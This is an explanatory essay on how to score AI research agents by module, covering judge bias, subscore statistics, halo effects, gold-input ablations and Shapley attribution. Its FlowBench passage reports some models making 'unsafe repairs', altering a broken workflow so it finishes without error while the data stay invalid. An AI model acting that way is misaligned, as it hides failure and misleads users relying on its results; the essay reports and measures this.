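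In *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models took tests written by one another and by humans. The researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group. On average, this ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own mathematics test than on a human-written one, and 0.058 higher on its own language understanding test. Wrong answer keys explained most of the advantage (67% in mathematics and 80% in language), because a model that writes a wrong answer into the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test.

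This matters less for EduResearchBench, at least in tasks such as the review task, where its judges have no answer key. GPT-5 and Gemini could still benefit from familiar subjects and phrasing. These effects were small in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, so they probably don't explain most of GPT-5's 0.73-point lead over Qwen-2.5, but nobody has measured them for research writing.

The choice of judges also helps, because models tend to favor text from their own family. Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving one or more families for grading alone. Yue and colleagues did this by using Doubao and DeepSeek as judges, neither of which is among the eight tested models.

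Yue and colleagues asked five human experts to compare answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 100 test items covering all 24 tasks. For each item, the experts chose the better answer or declared a tie, considering content, logic and academic standards. The paper doesn't report how often either model won or how often the experts agreed with the judges.

Even a favorable outcome would leave the main argument partly unchecked. The experts compare two answers to the same question, never a review with a methods section, so their judgments can show whether GPT-5 is better than Gemini at that task but not whether GPT-5 is better at reviewing than at quantitative research. The difference between 4.03 and 3.12 could partly reflect stricter criteria in one module.

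A worked example in the paper shows how much scores can depend on the criteria. The models had to extract educational hotspots from a text about teaching pupils to translate Latin, with credit for links to policy and to trends such as AI. EduWrite received a perfect 5.0. GPT-5 received 4.0, losing credit for saying too little about policy, and Qwen-2.5 received 3.8, partly because it added policy implications that were not in the text. The printed excerpt doesn't mention policy, so it is hard to see what GPT-5 should have added.

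### FlowBench: planning, recovery and interpretation

*FlowBench* (2026), by Alina Kurjan and Adam Cribbs of Entelo Bio, applies modular scoring to bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data. Its parts match the work of a single project more closely than EduResearchBench's do. It separately scores planning an analysis, recovering from faults and interpreting results, and also measures how faithfully a system reproduces the final output. The researchers tested 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

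*Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?* by Cribbs describes two kinds of prompt in the planning test. One kind names the tools to use, and most models score at or near 100% on the standard versions. The other gives only the data and the biological goal, such as a table of genes whose activity differs between treated and untreated samples. Every model's pass rate on these prompts is between 44% and 57%, although the most expensive model costs about 792 times as much to run as the cheapest.

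A plan passes only if it reproduces one of the tool combinations that the researchers approved in advance. All the models fail on the same block of prompts. Cribbs attributes this to the models choosing the wrong tools, which may well be right, but the same pattern could appear if the approved list left out some valid combinations.

To test fault recovery, the researchers break an analysis, for instance by cutting a data file short. Some faults can't be repaired, and the safe response is to stop and report them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 75% of these cases and never made an unsafe repair. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made unsafe repairs in 50%, changing the workflow so that it finished without an error even though the data were still invalid. A test that checked only whether the program ran would count these as successes.

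The interpretation test gives models finished results from real analyses. The models scored roughly 74–80% on multiple-choice questions and 73–77% on open-ended ones, and did worse when they had to reason from the data than when they could rely on textbook knowledge. They all declined to answer questions that the evidence couldn't settle, but many had tried to repair unfixable files. Recognizing an unanswerable question and recognizing an unfixable fault therefore seem to be different skills, which a single score for caution would not distinguish.

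FlowBench also varies the agent itself through its harness, FlowAgent, which lets researchers switch off components or replace the underlying model. No plan was structurally complete without an explicit list of which steps depend on which, but all were when the agent had that list and the model checked its plan for omissions. Having the model try again after an automatic check reduced completeness by 23.7 percentage points, although this step also appears to be a safeguard.

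Cribbs calls choosing the tools "the real bottleneck." The contrast between the two kinds of prompt is decent evidence that tool choice limits plan quality, since naming the tools is much like supplying a gold input. It is weaker evidence that tool choice limits the finished analysis. The interpretation test starts from completed results, so a bad plan can't affect it.

Interpretation could limit the final result more. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark on the chemical regulation of gene activity, agents using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each passed 39% of their attempts. Agents often found the right files and computed useful intermediate results, but failed when a task required scientific judgement about a particular type of experiment. For those tasks, naming the right tools in the prompt might do little to improve the answer.

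## When module scores say more than the total

EduResearchBench and FlowBench report separate scores because their designers divided the work into parts. Exam boards have also long reported a subscore for each section, such as mathematics or reading, along with the total, so that candidates know what to study. But a subscore can mislead candidates if it depends on only a few questions, or if all the sections measure much the same ability. Specialists in educational measurement have a test for whether a subscore is worth reporting, which evaluators can also apply to benchmark modules.

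### Haberman's test

The test comes from Haberman (2008), *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, and distinguishes observed scores from true scores. Suppose an evaluator tests many agents separately on the search, design, analysis and draft of papers like the one on class size, and is deciding whether to publish the analysis score. An agent's observed analysis score is partly luck, because a different set of tasks would have given a somewhat different result. Its true analysis score is the average it would get over infinitely many equivalent sets of tasks. The evaluator can estimate the true analysis score from either the observed analysis score or the observed total. By Haberman's criterion, the observed analysis score adds value only if it gives the better estimate.

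Without any scores, an evaluator's best guess for every agent is the group average. Haberman's measure is the proportion by which an estimate reduces the mean squared error of that guess, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect estimate. For an estimate from the subscore, the measure equals the subscore's reliability, which is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of the test. For an estimate from the total, it equals r² × R, where r is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total, and R is the reliability of the total.

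Suppose the analysis score has a reliability of 0.70, the total has a reliability of 0.90, and their true scores correlate at 0.95. The total then removes 0.95² × 0.90 = 0.81 of the error in estimating an agent's true analysis score, while the analysis score removes 0.70. The evaluator would learn more about the agent's analysis from its total than from its analysis score, because the total draws on several times as many tasks and, at a correlation of 0.95, the other tasks measure almost the same ability.

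If the true scores correlated at 0.70, the total would remove only 0.70² × 0.90 = 0.44 of the error, and the analysis score would remove much more. The two would remove equal shares at a correlation of about 0.88. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, suggested dividing the share of error the subscore removes by the share the total removes. A ratio above 1 favors reporting the subscore. The ratio is 0.86 at a correlation of 0.95 and 1.59 at a correlation of 0.70.

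### How often exams pass

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) analyzes an American exam for future elementary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects. The table shows the share of the error that each estimate removes.

| | Estimate from the subscore | Estimate from the total |
|---|---|---|
| **Language arts and reading** | 0.71 | 0.72 |
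| **Mathematics** | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| **Social studies** | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| **Science** | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Of the four subjects, only mathematics passes. An invented candidate with a nearly average total scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4. Her estimated true score in mathematics is 13.1 based on her mathematics score alone, 18.3 based on her total alone, and 14.4 based on a weighted combination of the two. In all four subjects, such combinations removed more of the error (0.79 to 0.87) than either score did alone. An evaluator could publish module scores adjusted in this way, though users might object that an agent's score for analysis would then depend partly on how well it searched the literature.

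Scores from short tests are especially unreliable. Sinharay and colleagues split the mathematics and science questions into three roughly equivalent forms, each with ten questions per subject. On one form, 384 people scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, so a teacher would probably have told them to study science. On another form, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science. The science score on one form also correlated more strongly with the total score on another form (0.50) than with the science score on that form (0.42). A developer who uses ten tasks per module to decide which module to fix risks being misled in the same way.

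In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, Sinharay (2010) applied Haberman's test to 25 real exams and found that no subscore added value on 16 of them. Only some subscores did on the other nine, which averaged at least 24 questions per subscore. In simulations, a subscore generally needed about 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85, after correction for unreliability. In *Added Value of Subscores for Tests With Polytomous Items*, Gorney and Sinharay (2024) found better results for tests whose questions allow partial credit, which is encouraging for benchmarks that grade answers from 1 to 5.

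How much module scores add to the total also depends on how the evaluator divides the test. *IRT scoring procedures for TIMSS data* examines countries' results on an international mathematics test. Scores on the test's usual content domains correlate above 0.95 with one another, so each domain adds little to the others. Subscores derived from statistical patterns in the answers correlate at only 0.15 to 0.63. A benchmark's designers may choose modules that sound distinct but rank models in almost the same order.

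Passing the test shows that a score is informative about its own module, but that module could still have almost no effect on the finished paper. Even for human students, Sinharay and colleagues found a lack of evidence that feedback from subscores improves later performance.

### The variation in EduResearchBench's scores

Haberman's test requires the reliability of the module scores, which Yue and colleagues do not report for EduResearchBench, so readers cannot run it from the published results. But the paper's table of eight models' scores on six modules allows a simpler calculation, which divides the variation in the 48 scores into three parts.

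The average of all 48 scores is 2.909. GPT-5's average over the six modules is 3.662, or 0.753 higher. The average for quantitative research over the eight models is 2.669, or 0.240 lower. If only the general strength of the model and the general level of the module mattered, GPT-5 would score 2.909 + 0.753 − 0.240 = 3.42 in quantitative research. It actually scores 3.12, which leaves a remainder of −0.30. Repeating this for every score and squaring the differences gives the following split:

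| Source of variation | Calculation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Differences between models** | 6 modules × 1.865, the sum of the models' squared differences from 2.909 | 11.19 | 66.5% |
| **Differences between modules** | 8 models × 0.503, the sum of the modules' squared differences from 2.909 | 4.02 | 23.9% |
| **Remainders** | sum of the 48 squared remainders | 1.61 | 9.6% |
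| **Total** | sum of the 48 squared differences from 2.909 | 16.82 | 100% |

About two thirds of the variation therefore comes from some models being better than others at nearly everything, which an overall score already captures. Another 24% comes from modules on which all the models tend to score high or low. This part can't distinguish one model from another, and it may reflect the difficulty of the tasks or the strictness of the judges. Only the last 10% includes the strengths and weaknesses of particular models, which a developer hopes to find in module scores, but it also includes some noise.

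About half of that 10% follows a simple pattern. When one model's average is a point higher than another's, its score tends to be about 1.4 points higher in theory and survey writing but only 0.6 points higher in quantitative research. Quantitative research therefore appears to be a relative weakness for strong models and a relative strength for weak ones. This could be because the skills actually develop differently, or because the criteria make high scores harder to reach in quantitative research.

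The split also depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Their table includes both GPT-5 and writing models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which guarantees large differences in general strength. Among the three models with averages between 2.9 and 3.2 (Qwen-2.5-72B, InnoSpark and EduWrite), differences between models account for only 12% of the variation, differences between modules for 76%, and the remainders for 13%. A developer choosing among these three would learn about as much from their individual profiles as from their averages.

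Eight models are also too few to establish how closely two skills are related. The quantitative score correlates at 0.94 with the average of the other five modules. If the models were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.72 to 0.99, nearly the whole distance between the two invented cases above. They are not a random sample, and at least three belong to or derive from the Qwen family. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method does not account for sampling variability. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, showed how to add statistical tests to the method, but with eight models such tests would rarely be conclusive.

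Module scores can still be useful despite the small share for individual profiles. EduResearchBench has roughly 220 test items for each task, so luck in the choice of items probably matters much less than on a school exam. If a module had a reliability of 0.98 and the total 0.99, the module score would be the better estimate of performance on that module even at a correlation of 0.95 (0.98 against 0.89). Module scores from large benchmarks could therefore pass Haberman's test where those from exams fail. But this kind of reliability only measures how consistent scores would be across different items, and a different judge might still give different results.

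### What a 3 means in different modules

On the exam for teachers, the average scores in the four subjects were 25.0, 19.4, 17.0 and 17.2 out of 30. A candidate who scored 17 in both reading and science is about average in science but far below average in reading. Someone comparing only the raw scores would conclude that the two subjects need equal attention.

EduResearchBench has the same problem. The judge's instructions are specific to each task, so a 3 for a review and a 3 for an account of sampling may have little in common except the 1-to-5 scale. The models' scores are also much closer together in some modules than in others, ranging from 2.19 to 3.12 in quantitative research and from 1.50 to 3.63 in theory and survey writing.

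One way around this is to compare each model with the others in the same module. In points, GPT-5's lead over the average of the eight models is smallest in quantitative research (0.45). In standard deviations, its lead is smallest in reviewing, at 1.3 compared with 1.5 in quantitative research. Reviewing is therefore GPT-5's best module by raw score but its worst by this measure, and it is the only module in which another model beats it. With only eight models, though, the difference between 1.3 and 1.5 means very little.

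Human scores would be a better reference point, but Yue and colleagues do not report how experts would score on the tasks. If experienced education researchers averaged 3.1 on the quantitative tasks and 4.8 on the review task, GPT-5 would match them in its supposedly weak module and fall behind in its supposedly strong one.

Nor does a low score always mean inability, since a model may decline a task or put little effort into it.

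### How the lowest module depends on the judge

The main table of EduResearchBench averages the scores of two judges, Doubao and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table below gives each judge's scores separately for GPT-5 on the Chinese tasks, the only ones that cover all six modules. The last column shows how much higher Doubao's scores are than DeepSeek's, averaged across all eight models.

| Module | GPT-5, judged by Doubao | GPT-5, judged by DeepSeek | Average gap, eight models |
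|---|---|---|---|
| **Topic recommendation** | 4.36 | 3.79 | 0.42 |
| **Quantitative research** | 3.15 | 3.01 | 0.19 |
| **Qualitative research** | 4.18 | 3.57 | 0.66 |
| **Policy analysis** | 3.83 | 2.91 | 0.76 |
| **Theory and survey writing** | 4.29 | 2.97 | 0.98 |
| **Peer review** | 4.50 | 3.55 | 0.60 |

Quantitative research is clearly GPT-5's lowest-scoring module when Doubao is the judge. With DeepSeek as judge, policy analysis is lowest, followed by theory and survey writing, which Doubao scores among GPT-5's better modules. A developer who had only DeepSeek's scores would probably not work on quantitative research first.

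The judges agree much more on the order of the models. They rank all eight identically by overall score on the same tasks, except for Qwen-2.5 and InnoSpark, which Doubao separates by only 0.01. This is good evidence that the overall ranking does not depend on which of the two judges scores the models, but it also shows that judges who agree on the ranking can still disagree on the profiles.

Much of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek's strictness in particular modules. It scores theory and survey writing almost a point lower than Doubao, but quantitative research only 0.19 lower. Subtracting the eight-model average in each module removes this difference. GPT-5's lead over the average is then smallest in quantitative research with either judge (0.26 points with Doubao and 0.32 with DeepSeek), although its lead in policy analysis with DeepSeek is almost the same, at 0.33. Comparing models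 within a module is therefore safer here than comparing one model's raw scores across modules.

Subtracting averages doesn't resolve every disagreement between judges. Doubao gives EduWrite 4.19 for policy analysis, which ties for EduWrite's highest module score and is 0.57 above InnoSpark's. DeepSeek gives EduWrite 2.70 for the same module, which is EduWrite's second-lowest score and slightly below InnoSpark's 2.72. The large gain in policy analysis from staged training also comes from Doubao's scores alone, so it needs confirmation from another judge.

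A judge can be good at marking one kind of work and poor at another, so using the same judge for every module does not ensure that the marks are equally accurate. In *Exposía*, Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) had language models mark 55 student research proposals and 110 student reviews, and compared the results with course instructors' marks. GPT-5.2 matched the instructors best on proposals but was among the worst on reviews, while Llama 3.3 showed the reverse pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on both.

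### Halo effects

Marks for different qualities can also be too similar. In education, analytic marking gives separate marks for qualities such as organization and spelling, while holistic marking gives a single overall mark. Analytic marking takes longer but should help a writer more. It loses much of this advantage if the marker's overall impression influences each mark, which psychologists call a halo effect.

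Similar marks may reflect either a real overlap between the qualities being marked or the rater's bias. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call the first true halo and the second illusory halo. A researcher who understands the class-size problem well will probably produce both a better design and a clearer explanation of it, so an honest marker should often give the two similar marks.

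In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) tested whether a rater's impression of one trait affects their marks for others. Raters scored 2,000 student essays for development, organization, voice and conventions such as spelling. Each of four groups of 40 raters marked only one trait, which ruled out this effect, while another group marked all four. Correlations between traits ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 when separate raters marked them and from 0.55 to 0.75 when the same raters did. The correlation between development and organization rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

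The raters were not randomly assigned to groups, but the increase appeared for every pair of traits. Raters who marked all four traits also agreed less with each other on each trait. Even when illusory halo was not possible, Lai and colleagues could distinguish at most two factors in the analytic marks. Earlier studies they review suggest this is because it may be useful to separate mechanics from the rest of writing quality, but not to divide the rest further.

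The features of a text that are easiest to notice seem to have the most effect on the marks for its other qualities. Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, asked 200 trainee teachers to mark English texts by sixth-grade learners on nine criteria, and compared their marks with those of trained experts. Spelling and vocabulary had the most influence on the marks for other criteria. The trainees' marks for communicative effect and for grammar depended more on other qualities of the text than on the one being marked. Polished prose in a research paper could similarly raise the mark for a weak design.

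Language models show related behavior. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, used 140 English essays, most by Asian learners, with reference scores from 12 consistent human raters. When they asked GPT-4.1 to mark only language complexity, its marks correlated at 0.848 with the reference scores for complexity. When they asked for a holistic mark instead, the correlation with those scores was 0.927. For the writer's willingness to communicate, GPT-4.1's direct marks correlated at 0.340 with the reference scores, and its holistic marks at 0.910.

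The human scores partly explain this. The reference scores for complexity correlated at 0.993 with those for overall quality, so a good holistic score was almost bound to predict complexity well. The raters also gave their holistic scores first, which may have pulled their other scores closer to the holistic ones. An LLM judge that can't tell the qualities apart could therefore pass a benchmark that validates judges by their correlation with human analytic scores.

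Bannò and colleagues propose a stricter test. They put the scores for all ten qualities on a common scale, identify those on which an essay is unusually weak or strong compared with its own average, and check whether a judge identifies the same ones. On a 100-point measure that penalizes false alarms more than omissions, GPT-4.1 scored 33.7 for finding weaknesses and 32.0 for finding strengths, compared with 31.4 and 34.6 for a single human rater. Guessing would score about 12. The best current models are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and may do better on this test, but correlations alone would not show whether they do.

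One remedy is to mark each criterion in a separate prompt, much as Lai and colleagues gave each trait to separate raters. When Bannò and colleagues did this, the holistic prompt often still matched the reference scores better. Zyska and colleagues found that marking all criteria in one prompt matched the instructors' marks more closely than marking one at a time. The models may have interpreted each criterion better when the prompt included the others. But each instructor also marked all the criteria for a given text, so the combined prompt could have matched their marks better partly by reproducing the instructors' halo effects.

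Reducing halo does not always make marks more accurate. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of admissions interviews, notes that an accurate overall impression can improve specific ratings, so controlling for it sometimes does more harm than good. The total can outperform a module score on Haberman's test for a closely related reason. Marks influenced by an overall impression may be accurate on average and still be useless for finding a particular model's weakness.

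Defenders of modular scoring can reply that clear criteria and checkable answers leave less room for a general impression to affect the scores, and the evidence partly supports them. According to the review by Trüb and colleagues, the halo effect in the essays that Lai and colleagues studied was weakest for writing conventions, which are mostly governed by rules, and strongest for organization. On a benchmark, a program can check whether code runs or whether an estimate matches a known value, and fluent prose does not affect the result.

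Written criteria are less effective when someone still has to interpret them. Trüb and colleagues describe an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn in which raters using a rubric gave good marks for content to a well-written text that did not address the required content. Zyska and colleagues asked whether a student proposal stated a clear research question, a criterion worth up to two points. GPT-5.2 gave the proposal 0, Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 1 and Llama 3.3 gave it 2. The two instructors gave it 0 and 1, so their marks did not provide a single correct answer either.

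For the class-size paper, an evaluator could rerun the regressions and check whether the agent worked out enrollment from pupils' birthdays. Separate marks for these steps would depend little on who assigned them. The evaluator would still need judgement to decide whether the paper explains convincingly why the cap of 40 pupils allows a causal conclusion. Before treating a low mark for that explanation as a separate weakness, a developer would want to know whether a second judge also marked it lower than the rest of the paper.

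## Testing a pipeline with correct inputs and swapped components

Suppose an agent's paper on class size gets low marks for both its design and its analysis, and a second judge agrees. To find out which to fix first, the developer has to change only one part of the system, rerun the later stages and grade the new papers.

One way to look for a pipeline's bottleneck is to replace one stage's output with a correct ("gold") version and measure how much the final result improves. Let Y(design, analysis) be the average mark out of 6 for the finished papers, where each stage's output is either the agent's own or gold. Suppose Y(own, own) is 2.0. If Y(gold, own) is 3.5, a correct design raises the average mark by 1.5 points. If Y(own, gold) is 2.5, correct estimates for the agent's own design raise it by 0.5. The design is then the more likely bottleneck.

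Both gains are differences between noisy averages. If marks for repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of eight runs each has a standard error of √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5, as large as the gain from correct estimates. A gold input also shows only what a perfect fix would achieve. If the developer can make the design only somewhat better, the gain may be much smaller than 1.5, and a modest improvement in the analysis could be a better use of effort.

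### Gold inputs in ADRA-Bank

Guo and colleagues designed ADRA-Bank, first released as Dr.Mi-Bench, to test research systems with and without gold inputs. It has 200 tasks in ten fields, from medicine to finance, each based on one published research paper or review. For each task, experts wrote a question that the paper answers, a plan of five to ten sub-tasks, a list of evidence, and 15 to 20 true-or-false statements about the paper's content.

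The table shows what the planner π, the retriever ρ and the reasoner σ receive in each mode. Q is the question, T the plan, E the evidence and R the report. An asterisk marks a gold input.

| | End-to-end mode | Isolated mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner** | T = π(Q) | T = π(Q) |
| **Retriever** | E = ρ(Q, T) | E = ρ(Q, T\*) |
| **Reasoner** | R = σ(Q, T, E) | R = σ(Q, T\*, E\*) |

In the isolated mode, a bad plan cannot make the search or the report worse. The planner's test is the same in both modes because planning is the first stage. In practice, Guo and colleagues used the isolated mode only for planning and reasoning, and tested retrieval only in complete runs.

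To score a model's plan, an LLM judge compares each of the plan's sub-tasks with each sub-task in the gold plan. Precision is the share of the model's sub-tasks that have a match, recall is the share of gold sub-tasks that the model covers, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Five closed models had average F1 scores of 24% to 28%, while the open-weight models, which were all small, scored below 19%.

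In complete runs, four agents had a retrieval accuracy of 62% to 76% on research papers but less than 4% on reviews. The gap is partly due to the scoring. For a research paper, the gold evidence is the paper itself, so the agent has to find only one item. For a review, the gold evidence is the whole bibliography, and the score is the number of items in both the agent's list and the bibliography, divided by the number in either. If an agent lists 40 papers and 20 of them are in a review's 200-item bibliography, it scores 20 / 220, or 9%, although half of its list is correct.

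For reasoning, the score depends on how well the report settles the true-or-false statements. Gemini's F1 was 47.8% in complete runs and 56.4% when it was given a gold plan and gold evidence. F1 seems to reflect what readers value, since experts who compared 100 pairs of reports had preferences that agreed with the F1 scores about 86% of the time.

### Whether planning limits the reports most

Guo and colleagues conclude that planning is the strongest limit on reasoning in their setting. They point first to the low planning scores, which show at most that planning is a weak module. The scores may also understate how good the plans are, because each task has only one reference plan. For example, an agent might propose to study class size by randomly assigning pupils. It would lose marks if the reference plan relied on the cap of 40 pupils, even though its plan might be better.

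Gemini's gain of 8.6 points with gold inputs doesn't settle the question either, because the isolated mode replaces both the plan and the evidence. The comparison is also between Google's research agent, which has its own search tools and instructions, and a standalone Gemini model. For Grok, the paper cites Grok 3 as the agent and Grok 4 as the isolated model, so the change of model could explain part of the difference.

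In a more direct test, reported in the appendix, Guo and colleagues gave the agents gold plans but let them do their own retrieval and reasoning. The accuracy of OpenAI's agent on the true-or-false statements rose from 58.7% to 70.9%, which the researchers take as confirmation that planning is a dominant bottleneck. But Gemini's F1 was slightly lower with gold plans (47.0%) than with its own (47.8%).

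The paper doesn't state how many tasks this experiment covered. All four agents' retrieval scores on research papers are multiples of ten (50%, 70%, 80% and 80%), which suggests that it included only ten research papers. Guo and colleagues probably used the same subset of 20 tasks as in another experiment, so the table takes the agents' scores with their own plans from that subset. The last column comes from standalone models by the same companies, tested on the full benchmark.

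| Reasoning accuracy | Own plan, own evidence | Gold plan, own evidence | Gold plan, gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 59.9% | 70.9% | 72.4% |
| **Gemini** | 55.7% | 60.5% | 78.1% |
| **Perplexity** | 49.0% | 56.2% | 73.2% |
| **Grok** | 31.9% | 42.7% | 68.7% |

Gold plans raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points. Adding gold evidence raised it by another 17 to 26 points for every system except OpenAI's, which gained only 1.5 points. Retrieval therefore looks like the more serious limit for three of the four systems. The evidence comparison is less reliable than the plan comparison, though, because the systems and the set of tasks also change. For research papers, gold evidence also means giving the model the paper that the statements are about.

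Even the gains from gold plans are uncertain. In the same appendix, the accuracy of OpenAI's agent in each field has a 95% margin of about 8 to 10 points, based on 20 papers per field. Using the same tasks in both conditions would make the comparison more precise, but the agents' results also vary between attempts. On the 20-task subset, four of the five agents were more accurate in the best of three attempts with their own plans than with a gold plan, although a user would need to know which attempt was best to get this benefit.

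Some gold plans also contain part of the answer. The plan for a task on concrete made with biochar, a charcoal-like material, includes an instruction to summarize measurements that show "lightweight density, adequate strength, and controlled water absorption." One of the task's statements is that the study evaluates properties such as crushing strength and water absorption. An agent could get this right by repeating its instructions. This might help explain why gold plans improved the reports of OpenAI's agent but left its overall retrieval accuracy at about 25%.

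The experiment is reasonable evidence that detailed plans help some agents, but it can't show that planning is the strongest limit. That would also require giving agents gold evidence while they keep their own plans. The order of the replacements could matter too. Good evidence might help an agent with a good plan much more than one with a poor plan, and the table measures only the effect of evidence when the plan is already good.

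### Swapping components in CapaBench

Many parts of an agent have no single correct output that an evaluator could supply. For example, an agent can reflect usefully on a failed regression in many ways. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by swapping models instead. Its benchmark, CapaBench, has more than 1,500 tasks in seven areas, including shopping, mathematics and operating a computer. None of the tasks is a full research project, but the method would work on a research agent with separate components.

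The CapaBench agent has four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Planning first breaks the task into steps. Reasoning then assesses the current situation, and action turns its conclusion into a command or tool call. Reasoning and action alternate until the task ends. When something goes wrong, reflection looks for the cause, and its advice is included in the next round of reasoning.

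The researchers run all four modules with a small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, then replace it with a stronger model in some of them. Each module can use either model, so they test all 2⁴ = 16 combinations on the same tasks. They measure only the success of the whole agent, so they don't have to judge whether a plan is good.

The benefit of upgrading one module may depend on which others already have the stronger model. To divide the total gain among them, Yang and colleagues use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine upgrading the modules one at a time in every possible order. A module's Shapley value is the average change in success at the moment of its own upgrade:

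φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of modules, S is a set of modules that does not include module i, and v(S) is the success rate when only the modules in S have the stronger model. The sum covers every possible S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the modules in S come before i.

A hypothetical agent has two modules, a planner and an executor. It succeeds on 20% of its tasks with neither upgraded, 18% with only the planner upgraded, 50% with only the executor upgraded, and 63% with both.

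| | Change if upgraded first | Change if upgraded second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner** | 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02 | 0.63 − 0.50 = 0.13 | 0.055 |
| **Executor** | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.63 − 0.18 = 0.45 | 0.375 |

The two values add up to 0.43, the total gain from 0.20 to 0.63. The values always add up to the total gain, and a module that never changes the result always gets zero. A developer who tested the new planner only in the original agent would reject it as slightly harmful. With the new executor, the planner adds 13 points, perhaps because the old executor couldn't follow the better plans.

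The same thing happens on CapaBench's 250 algebra problems. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, give the success rates for all 16 combinations of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model in 2024. The agent solved 21.6% of the problems with Llama in every module and 84.4% with Claude in every module. The Shapley values divide this gain of 62.8 points as follows:

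| Module given to Claude | Change if upgraded first | Change if upgraded last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | −3.2 points | +4.4 | 2.1 |
| **Reasoning** | +16.4 | +19.6 | 17.7 |
| **Action** | +37.2 | +42.8 | 39.8 |
| **Reflection** | 0.0 | +6.4 | 3.1 |

Swapping in only Claude's planner reduced success from 21.6% to 18.4%, although both papers describe this as an improvement. A success rate on 250 problems has a standard error of two to three points, so the drop could be due to chance, but the action module's larger effect could not. Action also had the largest value for the other models in the algebra test, except for Mistral-7B, which did worse than Llama in every module.

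Yang and colleagues then used the Shapley values to build mixed agents, using the model with the highest value for each module. In online shopping, the mixed agent succeeded on 43.3% of tasks, compared with 37.5% for the best single-model agent. In mathematics, the mixed agent reached 83.8%, below the 86.6% of an agent that used only Qwen2.5-32B. Each Shapley value was calculated from agents that combined Llama with one other model, so it doesn't measure how well a module works with modules from several models.

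As a check, Yang and colleagues had another model grade the steps of algebra solutions. Across the tested models, these grades correlated with the Shapley values at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. Ordinary module scores can therefore give a fair idea of which model plans better, at least on these tasks. But the correlations compare different models on the same module, so they don't show whether planning or action matters more to a given agent.

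### Changing the baseline model

A Shapley value measures improvement over a baseline, so an excellent planner will get a low value if the baseline planner is also excellent. To see how much the choice of baseline matters, Yang and colleagues repeated the robot cooperation tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the baseline instead of Llama. The sizes of the values changed, so they compared how each pair of tested models ranked on each module.

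The order was the same for 91.7% of pairs in reasoning, 86.1% in action, 72.2% in planning and 58.3% in reflection. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half of the pairs, so the result for reflection is not much better than chance. The 2025 paper reports an overall consistency of 85.2%, but its four figures average 77.1%. The 2026 paper repeats the 85.2% and leaves out the figure for reflection.

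The rankings for reasoning and action were largely consistent, which helps someone choose a model for one of those modules. But the consistency rates don't measure whether the ranking of modules within one agent also stays the same, which a developer looking for a bottleneck needs to know.

### Why low credit does not identify a bottleneck

A module's Shapley value measures how much a past upgrade helped, so the module with the lowest value is not necessarily the bottleneck, the stage where the next improvement would help most. Claude's planning module contributed only 2.1 points in algebra. The problems may need little planning, Llama's plans may already have been adequate, or both models may have planned badly. In the last case, a good planner could raise success well above 84.4%, and planning would be the bottleneck despite its low value.

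A high value is just as ambiguous. Action scored 39.8 points because Claude did it much better than Llama, but action could still cause most of the remaining failures, or Claude could already be so reliable at it that further work on it would be wasted.

The Shapley value also averages over combinations that the developer would never use. Suppose an agent already uses Claude for action and solves 58.8% of the algebra problems. Upgrading reasoning next would add 10.8 points, planning 4.4 and reflection 3.2. These are the relevant numbers for choosing the next upgrade, even though planning has a lower Shapley value than reflection. After the reasoning upgrade, reflection would add more than planning (10.4 points versus 8.4).

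In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether credit helps developers choose what to improve. They built teams of four to six agents, mostly with GPT-5.4, for planning, office work, web research and programming tasks. An automatic optimizer rewrote the agents' prompts, and the researchers compared ways of choosing which agent should get its new prompt.

One method, from earlier work, removes agents from the team in different combinations and calculates Shapley values from the results. When this method was used to choose a single agent, the team succeeded on 44.2% of tasks on average. Lu and colleagues also tried the new prompts one agent at a time and chose the agent whose new prompt helped most. This raised success to 48.0% and used 12% fewer tokens than the first method to make the choice. Calculating Shapley values from the new prompts gave slightly higher success,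 49.1%, but used almost five times as many tokens as trying the prompts one at a time.

The comparison suggests that developers should test the kind of change they intend to make. Removal gives a lot of weight to agents that the team can't work without, such as an orchestrator that assigns the work and assembles the answer, even though the orchestrator's prompt may already be good. Similarly, removing the drafting stage from the class-size project would leave no paper, but that wouldn't show whether the drafting needs improvement.

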